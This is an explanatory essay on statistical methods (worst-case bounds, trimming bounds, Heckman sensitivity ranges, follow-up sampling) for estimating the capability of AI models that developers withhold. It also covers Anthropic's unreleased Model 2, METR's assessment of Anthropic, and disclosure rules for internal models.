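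A release gate is harder to detect this way than selective reporting because it removes all of a model's scores at once, on large and small benchmarks alike. A gate on true capability would create no difference between large and small benchmarks, just as it causes no drop in scores on re-evaluation.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) applied a related check to released language models. It studied how design choices such as architecture affect performance, and adjusted for the tendency of noisier estimates to look large. Its conclusions did not change, but the adjustments could not account for architectures that developers had tried without reporting the results, which the paper calls inherently unobservable.

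## Bounds and sensitivity ranges in place of a single corrected number

The corrections described so far all produce a single estimate by adding assumptions that outsiders mostly cannot check. Since the late 1980s, the economist Charles Manski has argued that analysts should first find the range of values the data allow without any assumption about the missing cases, then add assumptions one at a time and report how much each narrows the range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls a quantity partially identified if the data and assumptions confine it to a range narrower than the logical possibilities but wider than a single point.

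### Every average that the data allow

Suppose a developer releases 31 of its 100 trained models, and these average 80 on a test scored from 0 to 100. If $m$ is the average of the 69 unreleased models, the average for all 100 is

$$0.31 \times 80 + 0.69 \times m.$$

Public data contain no information about $m$, but it must lie between 0 and 100. The average for all 100 models is therefore between 24.8 and 93.8. The width of this range, 69 points, is the share of models withheld times the length of the scale. The range would be the same if the developer had released 31,000 of 100,000 models with the same average score.

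The same reasoning gives bounds for other quantities. If 25 of the 31 released models score above 75, then between 25% and 94% of all the trained models do. The median could be anywhere from 0 to 100, because more than half of the scores are missing. The best trained model scores at least as high as the best released one and could score as high as 100.

Bounds on a trend are even wider. Suppose that a year later the developer again releases 31 of 100 models, and their average is 85. The new bounds are 26.4 and 95.4, so the true average could have fallen by as much as 67 points or risen by as much as 71.

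These bounds exist only because the test has a lowest and a highest possible score. A capability index has neither, so without further assumptions the average over all trained models could be any number. If an analyst assumes that the unreleased models in the invented population average between 130 and 170, the 31 released models' average of 156.8 gives a range from 138 to 166 for the whole population.

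The calculation also requires the number of unreleased models. The table shows the bounds for 31 released models averaging 80 on the test.

| Unreleased models | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.5 | 84.9 |
| 69 | 24.8 | 93.8 |
| 969 | 2.5 | 99.4 |
| Unknown | just above 0 | just below 100 |

Without the number of withheld models, the bounds exclude almost nothing, but an upper limit on that number would be enough. If a developer credibly stated that it had withheld no more than 10 models, outsiders could use the first row even if the true number was 4.

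### Adding assumptions one at a time

Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Reporting the results in steps, each adding an assumption, lets readers stop at the last one they accept. For the developer with 69 unreleased models, the steps might look like this.

| Assumption about the unreleased models | Average of all 100 models |
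|---|---|
| None | 24.8 to 93.8 |
| They average no more than the released ones | 24.8 to 80 |
| They also average at least 50 | 59.3 to 80 |
| They average at most 20 points less than the released ones | 66.2 to 80 |
| They average the same as the released ones | 80 |

The last row is based on the assumption that the scores are missing at random, which Manski considers rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. The assumption would be implausible for a release gate, which is meant to separate better models from worse ones.

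The assumption in the second row is plausible for a developer that mainly withholds weak models, and it gives an upper limit of 80 even if nobody knows how many models the developer withheld. But a ceiling gate alone makes the assumption false. With the ceiling at 165 in the invented population, the released models average 148.6 and the withheld ones about 169. If a developer has both kinds of gate, whether the assumption holds depends on the mix of weak and strong models it withholds. Adding a floor at 150 makes the assumption true again, because the developer then withholds many weak models and only a few strong ones. It would become false if the developer stopped training weak models but kept withholding strong ones. Two of Anthropic's three unreleased models with known scores beat everything the company had released, so an analyst should not apply the assumption to its recent models without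 evidence about the other unreleased ones.

An exclusion restriction can also narrow the range without assuming a bell curve. Suppose 50 models finished training when serving hardware was plentiful, and the developer released 25 of them, averaging 78 on the test. Another 50 finished during a shortage, and it released 8, averaging 84. The bounds are 39 to 89 for the first group and 13.4 to 97.4 for the second. If hardware supply had nothing to do with capability, both groups have the same true average apart from chance, so that average must lie in both ranges, and therefore between 39 and 89. Pooling the groups would give a wider range, 26.2 to 93.2.

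In an example of Manski's, three doctors' patients have survival rates between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where the ranges overlap. The first range doesn't affect this result, even though it is the narrowest. If the three ranges had no value in common, the assumption of a common rate would be wrong, so this is one of the few assumptions about missing data that the data can sometimes refute.

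### Lee's trimming bounds

Bounds on the difference between two groups of models can be much narrower than bounds on an average if the models were randomly assigned to the groups. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) develops a method for such comparisons that needs neither an exclusion restriction nor a highest and lowest possible score.

Suppose a developer picks 100 of 200 planned models at random and trains them with a new technique. It releases 50 of these, averaging 160 on the capability index, and 40 of the other 100, averaging 157. The plain difference of 3 points may be misleading, because the technique also changed which models came out. Lee's method takes four steps:

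1. Calculate the surplus share, $p = (s_1 - s_0)/s_1$, where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the release rates with and without the technique. Here it is $(0.5-0.4)/0.5$, or 20%, so 10 of the 50 models came out only because of the technique.
2. Assume that these were the 10 weakest, and drop them. If they average 150, the remaining 40 average 162.5.
3. Assume instead that they were the 10 strongest, and drop those. If they average 170, the remaining 40 average 157.5.
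4. Subtract the other group's average of 157 from both results. The technique adds between 0.5 and 5.5 points.

The range applies only to models that the developer would have released with or without the technique. It depends on random assignment, which makes the two groups alike before the gate acts on them. The technique must also affect release in one direction only, so that it never causes the developer to withhold a model it would otherwise have released. A developer with both a floor and a ceiling could easily violate this condition, since a good technique lifts some models over the floor and others over the ceiling. Lee mentions bounds by Zhang and Rubin that don't need this condition, but they are informative only if the two release rates add up to more than 100%, so they would not be informative in the example, where the rates add up to 90%.

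Lee applied the method to Job Corps, a residential training programme for disadvantaged young Americans. The US Department of Labor had funded a study that randomly barred some eligible applicants from the programme for three years. Four years after assignment, about 61% of the programme group had jobs, compared with 57% of the control group. The extra workers made up 6.8% of the programme group's workers. After trimming them, the programme's effect on the logarithm of wages was between −0.019 and 0.093, or roughly −2% to 9%. Worst-case bounds, which fill in the missing wages with the highest or lowest plausible values, ran from −0.75 to 0.80, a range about 14 times as wide as Lee's.

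The range includes zero, but it was still informative. Participants had spent time in training instead of gaining work experience, which Lee estimated would have lowered their wages by about 0.058 if the training had taught them nothing useful. Even the lower bound was above that. At week 90, the two groups had almost equal employment rates, so there was hardly anything to trim, and the bounds were 0.042 and 0.043. The workers in the two groups also had similar backgrounds at that point, as one would expect if the programme affected employment in only one direction. (Sampling error still left a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.092.)

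Public comparisons between AI developers don't meet these conditions. Nobody assigned models to Meta or Anthropic at random, and the companies differ in compute, data and staff. Neither company's release gate is stricter for every model. Meta might release a very capable model that Anthropic would withhold as dangerous, while Anthropic might release a modest one that Meta would withhold as too small an improvement. Because neither company publishes its release rate, an outsider can't calculate how much to trim. A developer could meet the conditions internally by randomising a training choice across many small models, but this would give an estimate only for small models.

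### What the selection model implies without an exclusion restriction

Lee's bounds can be wide even where his conditions hold. Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection without Exclusion*, cite researchers who called their own bounds "quite wide and largely uninformative". Honoré and Hu ask how much the range narrows if the analyst accepts Heckman's two equations without assuming that unmeasured influences follow a bell curve or imposing an exclusion restriction. They do assume that these influences are independent of the measured ones, and that a characteristic such as compute has the same effect on every model.

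Suppose that high-compute models are more likely to be released than low-compute ones. In this statistical model, any combination of unmeasured influences that gets a low-compute model released would also get a high-compute one released. The share released must therefore be at least as large among high-compute models at every level of unexplained capability. The analyst draws a curve of released scores for each group, with the area under it equal to that group's release rate, and slides the low-compute curve to the right. Each distance at which it fits entirely under the high-compute curve is a possible value for the effect of compute.

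In a simulated example with a true effect of 1, this range was 0.626 to 1.00, compared with 0.389 to 1.238 for Lee's bounds. The true value was at the upper end, and Honoré and Hu proved that this always happens if the errors follow a joint bell curve with positive correlation. If no distance makes the curve fit, the selection model must be wrong.

With several characteristics, fixing the effect of one determines the rest, so the uncertainty has only one dimension. Honoré and Hu used this result to study the wage gap between third-generation Mexican-Americans and non-Hispanic whites in four US states. For women, they estimated bounds of −0.086 and −0.080 on the gap in log wages. The estimate was −0.013 with Heckman's two-step and −0.078 with maximum likelihood. The two-step estimate differed from the other results, and they took this as a reason to doubt the bell-curve assumption for women.

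The bounds were so narrow partly because the data covered 127,738 women, including those without jobs. A few dozen AI models would give very rough curves, and an outsider who didn't know the release rate at each level of compute couldn't scale them. The method also bounds only the effects of characteristics, not the average capability of all trained models, because an error distribution of unknown shape can have any average.

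### Fixing rho at a range of values

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst keeps the full Heckman model, including its assumption of normally distributed errors, but does not estimate the error correlation $\rho$, which the data determine poorly without a good exclusion restriction. Instead, the analyst sets $\rho$ to a series of values and reports the result for each. Copas and Li (1997), in *Inference for Non‐random Samples*, took this approach with a parameter for how far a sample departs from random selection. They examined how conclusions change when the parameter is slightly above or below zero, its value for a random sample.

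*Akaike Memorial Lecture 2020* (Copas, 2022) describes a hospital trial that shows why a range can be necessary in place of a single corrected number. Among kidney patients on a new form of dialysis, later entrants to the trial spent fewer days in hospital. Two models fitted the data almost equally well. One assumed that the decline was real and that selection played no part, while the other assumed that there was no real decline and that the way doctors chose patients for the new treatment had produced an apparent one. Determining which was right would have required knowing how the doctors made their choices.

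*On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (Cook, Lee and Newberger, 2021) provides Stata commands for the analysis. Cook, Lee and Newberger reanalyzed the data on 753 married women, assuming that no exclusion restriction was available. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.99 increased the estimated effect of a year of education on log wages from 0.107 to 0.184. They left out negative values of $\rho$ because they expected unmeasured ability to raise both a woman's wage and her chance of working. Analysts of AI capabilities can't exclude negative values as easily, because unmeasured ability may be the reason a developer withholds a model.

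When a valid exclusion restriction is available, trying a range of values for $\rho$ can also help find the best fit. The likelihood can have several peaks, and a program may stop at the wrong one. In one analysis of the same women, Stata's standard command gave a $\rho$ of −0.07, while the best fit was at 0.99. Using the best fit raised the estimated value of a year of education from $0.47 to $0.67 an hour. Cook and colleagues warn against choosing the best-fitting $\rho$ without an exclusion restriction, because the choice would again depend on the bell-curve assumption.

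The next table applies this analysis to the invented population. An outsider sees released scores that average 156.8 with a standard deviation of 8.6, and wants the average for all trained models. For each assumed $\rho$ and release rate, the formulas for the released mean and variance give the population's standard deviation and then its average. The true values, $\rho = 0.6$ and a release rate of 31%, give the correct average of 150.0.

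| Assumed $\rho$ | 50% released | 31% released | 16% released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 148.0 | 143.0 | 137.0 |
| 0.6 | 152.2 | 150.0 | 147.5 |
| 0.3 | 154.7 | 153.8 | 152.8 |
| 0 | 156.8 | 156.8 | 156.8 |
| −0.3 | 159.0 | 159.9 | 160.9 |
| −0.6 | 161.5 | 163.7 | 166.2 |
| −0.9 | 165.7 | 170.7 | 176.7 |

If the outsider knows the release rate of 31% but nothing about $\rho$, the answers in the table span almost 28 points. Knowing that the gate works mainly as a floor would halve that range, to 143.0–156.8. The release rate matters little if $\rho$ is close to zero, but a great deal if selection is strong.

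A trend can be less sensitive to $\rho$ than a level if $\rho$ stays constant. In the earlier example, where true capability rose by 10 points while the share released fell from 50% to 31%, a constant $\rho$ of 0.6 or −0.6 distorted the measured gain by only about 2 points. But if the developer had switched from a floor with a $\rho$ of 0.6 to a ceiling with a $\rho$ of −0.6, the released average would have fallen by 1.6 points.

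A sensitivity range is only as meaningful as the analyst's choice of plausible values for $\rho$, and few people have an opinion about a correlation between unmeasured influences. Copas concedes that the parameter in his method for publication bias "has no clear interpretation" in terms of identifiable aspects of the problem. For AI models, an analyst could instead vary the gap between the average scores of released and withheld models. At a release rate of 31%, each point of that gap lowers the estimated average of all trained models by 0.69 points, whatever the shape of the distribution. A former employee of a developer might be able to judge whether the withheld models were typically 5 or 20 points weaker.

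Readers can also use the gap to work out how much selection would overturn a claim, as with the number of hidden variants behind a leaderboard lead. Suppose two developers each release 31% of their models, and the released averages are 157 and 152. The first developer's trained models are better on average unless its gap is at least 7.2 points larger than the other's. Readers can then consider whether the two gates are likely to differ by that much.

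### Credible ranges and usable numbers

The main objection to worst-case bounds, that they are too wide to be useful, predates Manski's work. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar calculation in 1954 to allow for nonresponse in surveys, but by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting values were too large to use. A range from 24.8 to 93.8 gives a customer or a regulator little to act on. Its ends also describe implausible situations, such as a developer whose 69 unreleased models all score zero. Lee makes a similar point about his lower bound, which would be correct only if the people least likely to find work could earn the most.

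Defenders of single estimates can also argue that people often need a single number to make decisions. Manski reports that climate scientists combine the results of dozens of models into one projection, partly because they believe policymakers require one. A company comparing its models with a competitor's may also prefer a rough estimate to a range that covers most of the scale.

Manski replies that the precision of such estimates is false if it comes from an assumption nobody can defend. In the table above, one analyst could assume a $\rho$ of 0.6 and report 150.0, while another could assume −0.6 and report 163.7 from the same 31 scores. Manski calls such contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes". People who disagree about the gate can still agree on a range based on weak assumptions. This argument is strong for AI models because a few dozen released scores contain almost no information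 about $\rho$, so a single corrected average would mostly reflect the analyst's guess about it.

A range can also support a decision. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, favours the minimax-regret rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the result of the best decision possible with full knowledge. Suppose an agency wants to match the difficulty of its tests to the average capability of a developer's internal models. Each point too hard costs $1 million, and each point too easy costs $3 million. If the average lies between 143.0 and 170.7, the agency should aim for 163.8, which limits its regret to about $21 million at either end of the range.

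That number is usable, and it is not presented as an estimate of the average. But the rule depends only on the two ends of the range, which are often its least plausible values. If the release rate might be as low as 16%, the range widens to 137.0 to 176.7, and the target rises to 166.8. On an index without a highest or lowest score, the agency could not apply the rule without assuming limits. An agency with good reasons to consider some values of $\rho$ more likely than others could take the Bayesian approach, weighting the values by their probability and calculating an average. It would then have a single number again, and its critics could see which weights it had used.

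## What data on unreleased models would add

A range based on weak assumptions is wide because outsiders know little about the withheld models. Each fact a developer discloses about them can replace an assumption. The most useful disclosure would be scores for a random sample of unreleased models, which would give an unbiased estimate of the average over all trained models, however the developer decided which to release. No developer is known to have published such a sample, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several other kinds of data about unreleased models.

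### What each disclosure makes possible

| Disclosed about the unreleased models | Methods it allows | What the analyst must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Their number | Worst-case bounds, tobit correction | Limits on the missing scores, or a bell curve and a sharp gate |
| Their characteristics | Heckman two-step | A valid exclusion restriction and roughly normal errors |
| Scores that the developer chose to publish | Narrower bounds, a minimum for the best model | Limits on the scores still missing |
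| Scores for a random sample | Follow-up sampling | A complete list of trained models |

A count of unreleased models makes the tobit correction fairly precise if the gate is a sharp cut-off and scores are normally distributed. An analyst who doubts those assumptions can derive only bounds from the count.

Outsiders can learn more from a few extra scores if the models are drawn at random than if the developer chooses them. In the earlier example, 31 of 100 models averaged 80 on a test scored from 0 to 100, so the average for all 100 lay between 24.8 and 93.8. Suppose the developer publishes scores for ten unreleased models, which average 60. If outsiders assume nothing about how the developer chose them, the range shrinks to 30.8–89.8, because 59 scores are still missing. If the ten were drawn at random, outsiders could estimate the average for all 100 at 66.2, with a standard error of about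 3 points if the unreleased scores have a standard deviation of 15.

One score can be enough to estimate how capable the best existing model is. A developer can provide it by reporting its highest internal score, and even if the developer omits a stronger model, the published score is still a valid minimum unless luck on the test inflated it.

### Follow-up sampling

Survey statisticians solved a similar problem in the 1940s. Postal questionnaires were cheap, but many people didn't reply, and those who did were not typical. Interviewing everybody was too expensive. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau proposed combining the two methods in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946). The surveyor posts the questionnaire to a large sample, then sends interviewers only to a random selection of those who don't reply. Each person interviewed represents several non-respondents.

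For AI models, release plays the part of the reply. Suppose a developer trains $N$ models, releases $N_1$ and withholds $N_2$. An evaluator draws $r$ of the withheld models at random and tests them. The estimated average for all trained models is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{N_1}{N}\,\bar y_1 + \frac{N_2}{N}\,\bar y_2,$$

where $\bar y_1$ is the average of the released models and $\bar y_2$ the average of the withheld models that the evaluator tested. In the invented population with a floor at 155, the 31 released models average 161.4. If ten of the other 69, drawn at random, average 144.9, the estimate is

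$$0.31 \times 161.4 + 0.69 \times 144.9 = 150.0.$$

The only random error comes from the choice of those ten. If the withheld scores have standard deviation $s_2$, the standard error is

$$\frac{N_2}{N}\cdot\frac{s_2}{\sqrt r}\cdot\sqrt{1-\frac{r}{N_2}} = 0.69 \times \frac{7.0}{\sqrt{10}} \times 0.92 \approx 1.4.$$

The last factor shrinks toward zero as the evaluator tests a larger share of the withheld models. A 95% interval runs from about 147 to 153.

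| Withheld models tested | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0.5 |
| 69 | 0 |

The average score of released models is 11.4 points too high. Even three tests would, on average, bring the estimate much closer to the truth, but three scores are too few to show how large the remaining error might be.

These standard errors cover only the 100 models that the developer trained. The earlier ones for the truncation and tobit corrections also included chance variation in which 100 models a training process produces. Including that variation here raises the standard error with ten tests to 1.7. The tobit correction with a known count had the same standard error, but it required assuming a bell curve and a sharp floor, and ten random tests require neither assumption.

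The method is unbiased at any sample size because, across all possible draws, the average score of ten randomly chosen models equals the average of all 69 on average. This holds whether the developer withheld models for weakness, danger, cost or no consistent reason. With a floor at 155 and a ceiling at 160, the 15 released scores are nearly useless for a truncation correction, but follow-up tests of ten of the 85 withheld models would estimate the average with a standard error of 2.6 points.

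Follow-up tests on a random sample of withheld models can also correct estimates of trends. Suppose the true average rises from 150 to 160 in a year while the release floor stays at 155. The average among released models rises by only 3.7 points. Ten follow-up tests in each year would give an estimated gain of about 10 points, with a standard error of 1.5. In a regression on compute, the analyst would give each first-year model in the follow-up a weight of 6.9, because it represents 6.9 withheld models. This kind of weighting failed in Howe's simulations because an unmeasured factor affected selection. Here the evaluator picks the models at random, so nothing about a model affects its chance of being included.

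A random sample of 10 models from 69 has only a 14% chance of including the strongest withheld model, so an outsider who cares about the frontier should also ask for the top score.

### What could go wrong with the sample

The evaluator, not the developer, has to draw the sample. If the developer chose its ten strongest withheld models, they would average about 153.6, and the formula would give 156.0 for the whole population. The apparent standard error would be only 0.2 points, because ten models just below the floor have such similar scores. Choosing the ten weakest would give 141.4. A developer might choose the strongest to show investors how far ahead it is, or the weakest to reassure regulators that its unreleased models are unremarkable.

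The list must also be complete. If the developer left its 19 weakest models off the list and the evaluator drew from the other 50, the expected estimate would be 153.4, and nothing in the sample would reveal the omission. The evaluator could check the list against records of hardware use. A large training run is hard to hide because it occupies many chips for weeks, but small runs would be easier to leave out.

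If the developer refuses to let the evaluator test some of the sampled models, a little of the original problem returns, because the estimate then depends on what the analyst assumes about the missing scores. Each of the ten sampled models stands for 6.9% of the population, so if two are missing, raising both assumed scores from 130 to 170 would raise the estimate by 5.5 points.

Unreleased models may score below their potential, because a developer might abandon a model before training it to follow instructions or use tools. The evaluator should also retest the released models, because luck may have inflated their published scores. If the release decision was based on a test with an error of 3 points, using the published scores would make the estimate about 0.3 points too high.

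### Model 2 and the August 2026 risk report

The best-known disclosure about an unreleased model is in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one of a series the company publishes every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. The report described the model, called Model 2, as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one to Mythos Preview in April.

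新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) gives index scores of 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2, and credits them to prinz, a social-media user. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the report himself, puts Model 2 ahead of Mythos 5 by 1.5 points in *Anthropic Risk Report*, which matches the difference between those two scores.

Outsiders should not combine these scores with the ones Anthropic published in December. The December figures put the company's Fable line at 169.9 in June, almost 9 points above the August report's score for Mythos 5. Anthropic probably recalculated the index in between, so a trend line through both sets would show a false jump.

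The small lead may also understate what Model 2 can do for Anthropic. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give it a full range of general skills because it was meant for internal work. 新智元 reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, a test based on Anthropic's own research tasks, which is about 8 percentage points more than Mythos Preview, while human researchers scored 85%. A follow-up sample scored on a general index would miss much of the value of a specialised model.

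Some people on social media expected Anthropic to reverse its decision and release Model 2, but there is no sign that it did. METR still listed the model under its code name, separately from the public models, in a chart it published in November. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew that chart, noticed that Model 2 has the same date as a public model, and inferred that the two are different versions of one pretrained model. Anthropic's description of Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions is compatible with that inference.

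These disclosures are not a sample of any kind. An appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists all Claude models by release date, which leaves no place for a model that was never released. An evaluator would need a list sorted by training date.

### Pretraining loss as a substitute for scores

Loss is a good characteristic to disclose because developers can measure it on every model before deciding whether to release it. Pachocki's published figures for OpenAI cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that this loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Their chart includes one internal model. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models.

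Both curves therefore include at least one unreleased model, but those unreleased models are recent. OpenAI surely trained more than 13 models in four years, and no list shows which disappointing or abandoned runs are missing. So the curves help correct for a ceiling gate or a release delay, but hardly at all for a floor. The two companies' figures also can't be pooled, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

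Loss also doesn't measure the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems by trying and receiving feedback. Kaplan thinks loss predicts well how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on this later stage. Models with similar loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in loss.

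Even a fairly good predictor of capability would not remove the selection bias on its own. Suppose that loss explains half the variance in capability, and that the developer publishes the loss of all 100 models in the invented population. An outsider fits a line to the 31 released models and uses it to predict the scores of the other 69. With a floor at 155, the estimated average for all 100 models is 159.0, which is only 2.4 points below the released average and still 9 points too high. The estimate is too high because the fitted line is too flat and because released models score higher than unreleased models with the same loss.

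Loss is more useful when combined with a random sample. If the evaluator tests ten randomly chosen withheld models and knows the loss of all 69, they can check whether the ten have unusually high or low loss and adjust for it. This adjustment lowers the standard error from 1.4 points to about 1.2.

Developers might also manipulate loss figures if regulators started to rely on them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its measured perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text containing a Z. Subtler tricks are likely to exist, and Larsen et al. argue that competent auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets to find them.

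### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has come closest to the access that follow-up sampling would require. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

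The data METR got from Anthropic included scores for unreleased models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones and removes the problem of changing release delays. But METR worked from Anthropic's records and did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR therefore had many more scores than the public, but it had not drawn and tested a random sample.

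The assessment is rare evidence of how much unreleased models change a trend. METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this with an earlier figure of about 1.7 and attributes the increase to the newly included internal models. Mowshowitz argues that the public models' scores alone would also fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change in the growth rate, but that the internal models' scores rule this out.

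The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The 95% interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 1.7. dprkay found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the chart quite well. The blogger nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024) that Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 is visible in Epoch AI's public index even without internal models. The unreleased scores mainly helped METR judge whether the faster pace had lasted.

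Brinsa explains that the interval also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models for the fit. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Readers can check little of this. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and according to Brinsa it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Redaction can change the impression a document gives even if every public sentence is true. According to the public version of the August risk report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR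 agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can also catch ordinary errors. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the February report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". One such mistake can matter in a small survey, and a reader of the summary could not have noticed it.

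### What developers must disclose

Most legal duties begin when a model reaches customers. As enacted in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they make it available to others. For models used only internally, they must send summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the law doesn't require developers to report how many models they have trained or those models' capability scores. It covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The European Union's AI Act applies its duties for general-purpose models mainly to those placed on the EU market.

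Voluntary commitments currently produce more information. Anthropic produces its risk reports under version 3 of its safety policy, which the company can change. In the White House Accord, AI companies agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that loss measurements could contribute to them. Such a standard could include a list of training runs, which loss figures alone would not provide.

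Rules that apply only once a model is released do not cover the period when an internal model may matter most. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them to the public.

### Secrecy and security

Developers object that figures on unreleased models would help their competitors. In December 2026, Anthropic refused to give a committee of the British Parliament the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to the committee that the missing information was too commercially sensitive to share. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

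The objection is reasonable for training methods and for some of the characteristics that the Heckman method needs, but it is much weaker for follow-up sampling. The evaluator would have to publish only the estimated average and its standard error, without naming a model or describing its training. Anthropic has already published scores for individual unreleased models, which reveal more about its frontier than an average would. The count is more sensitive, because competitors could use it to estimate how many experiments a company can afford, but the evaluator could use the count without publishing it. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, as they do with METR.

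Security is a separate concern. Anthropic also redacts its risk reports where the text could increase the risk of misuse, and a model withheld for its hacking skills would be dangerous if stolen. But the evaluator doesn't need a copy of the model. The developer could run the chosen tests on its own hardware while the evaluator watched, or the evaluator could draw models from the list and look up their existing scores. Looking up scores takes less work, but the evaluator has to trust the developer's records.

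### Which checkpoints count as models

The hardest objection is that the evaluator can't draw a random sample from the list of models until someone decides whether checkpoints (snapshots taken during training), alternative finished versions and small experiments belong on it.

An average can be correct for whichever set of models it covers, but the choice of which models to count can change it more than sampling error does. Suppose the developer also lists an early checkpoint of each of its 31 released models, and each checkpoint scores 2 points less than the final version. The list grows from 100 to 131 entries, the average rises from 150 to 152.2, and the share withheld rises from 69% to 76%. If the developer instead adds 200 small experimental models that score around 110, the average over all 300 models is about 123.

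A workable rule would count every training run above a fixed amount of compute and use its last checkpoint. The evaluator and the developer would have to agree on the rule before the evaluator draws the sample, or the developer could choose the definition that gave the most convenient result. If outsiders are also interested in small experiments, the evaluator can draw a separate sample from those and report two averages.

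Later training complicates any such rule, because reinforcement learning can turn one pretrained model into several with very different abilities, as GPT-4o and o3 may illustrate. If dprkay is right that Model 2 shares its pretraining with a public model, a list of pretraining runs would cover both with one entry, marked as released. If the list instead had an entry for each finished version, Model 2 would be among the withheld models that an evaluator could draw.
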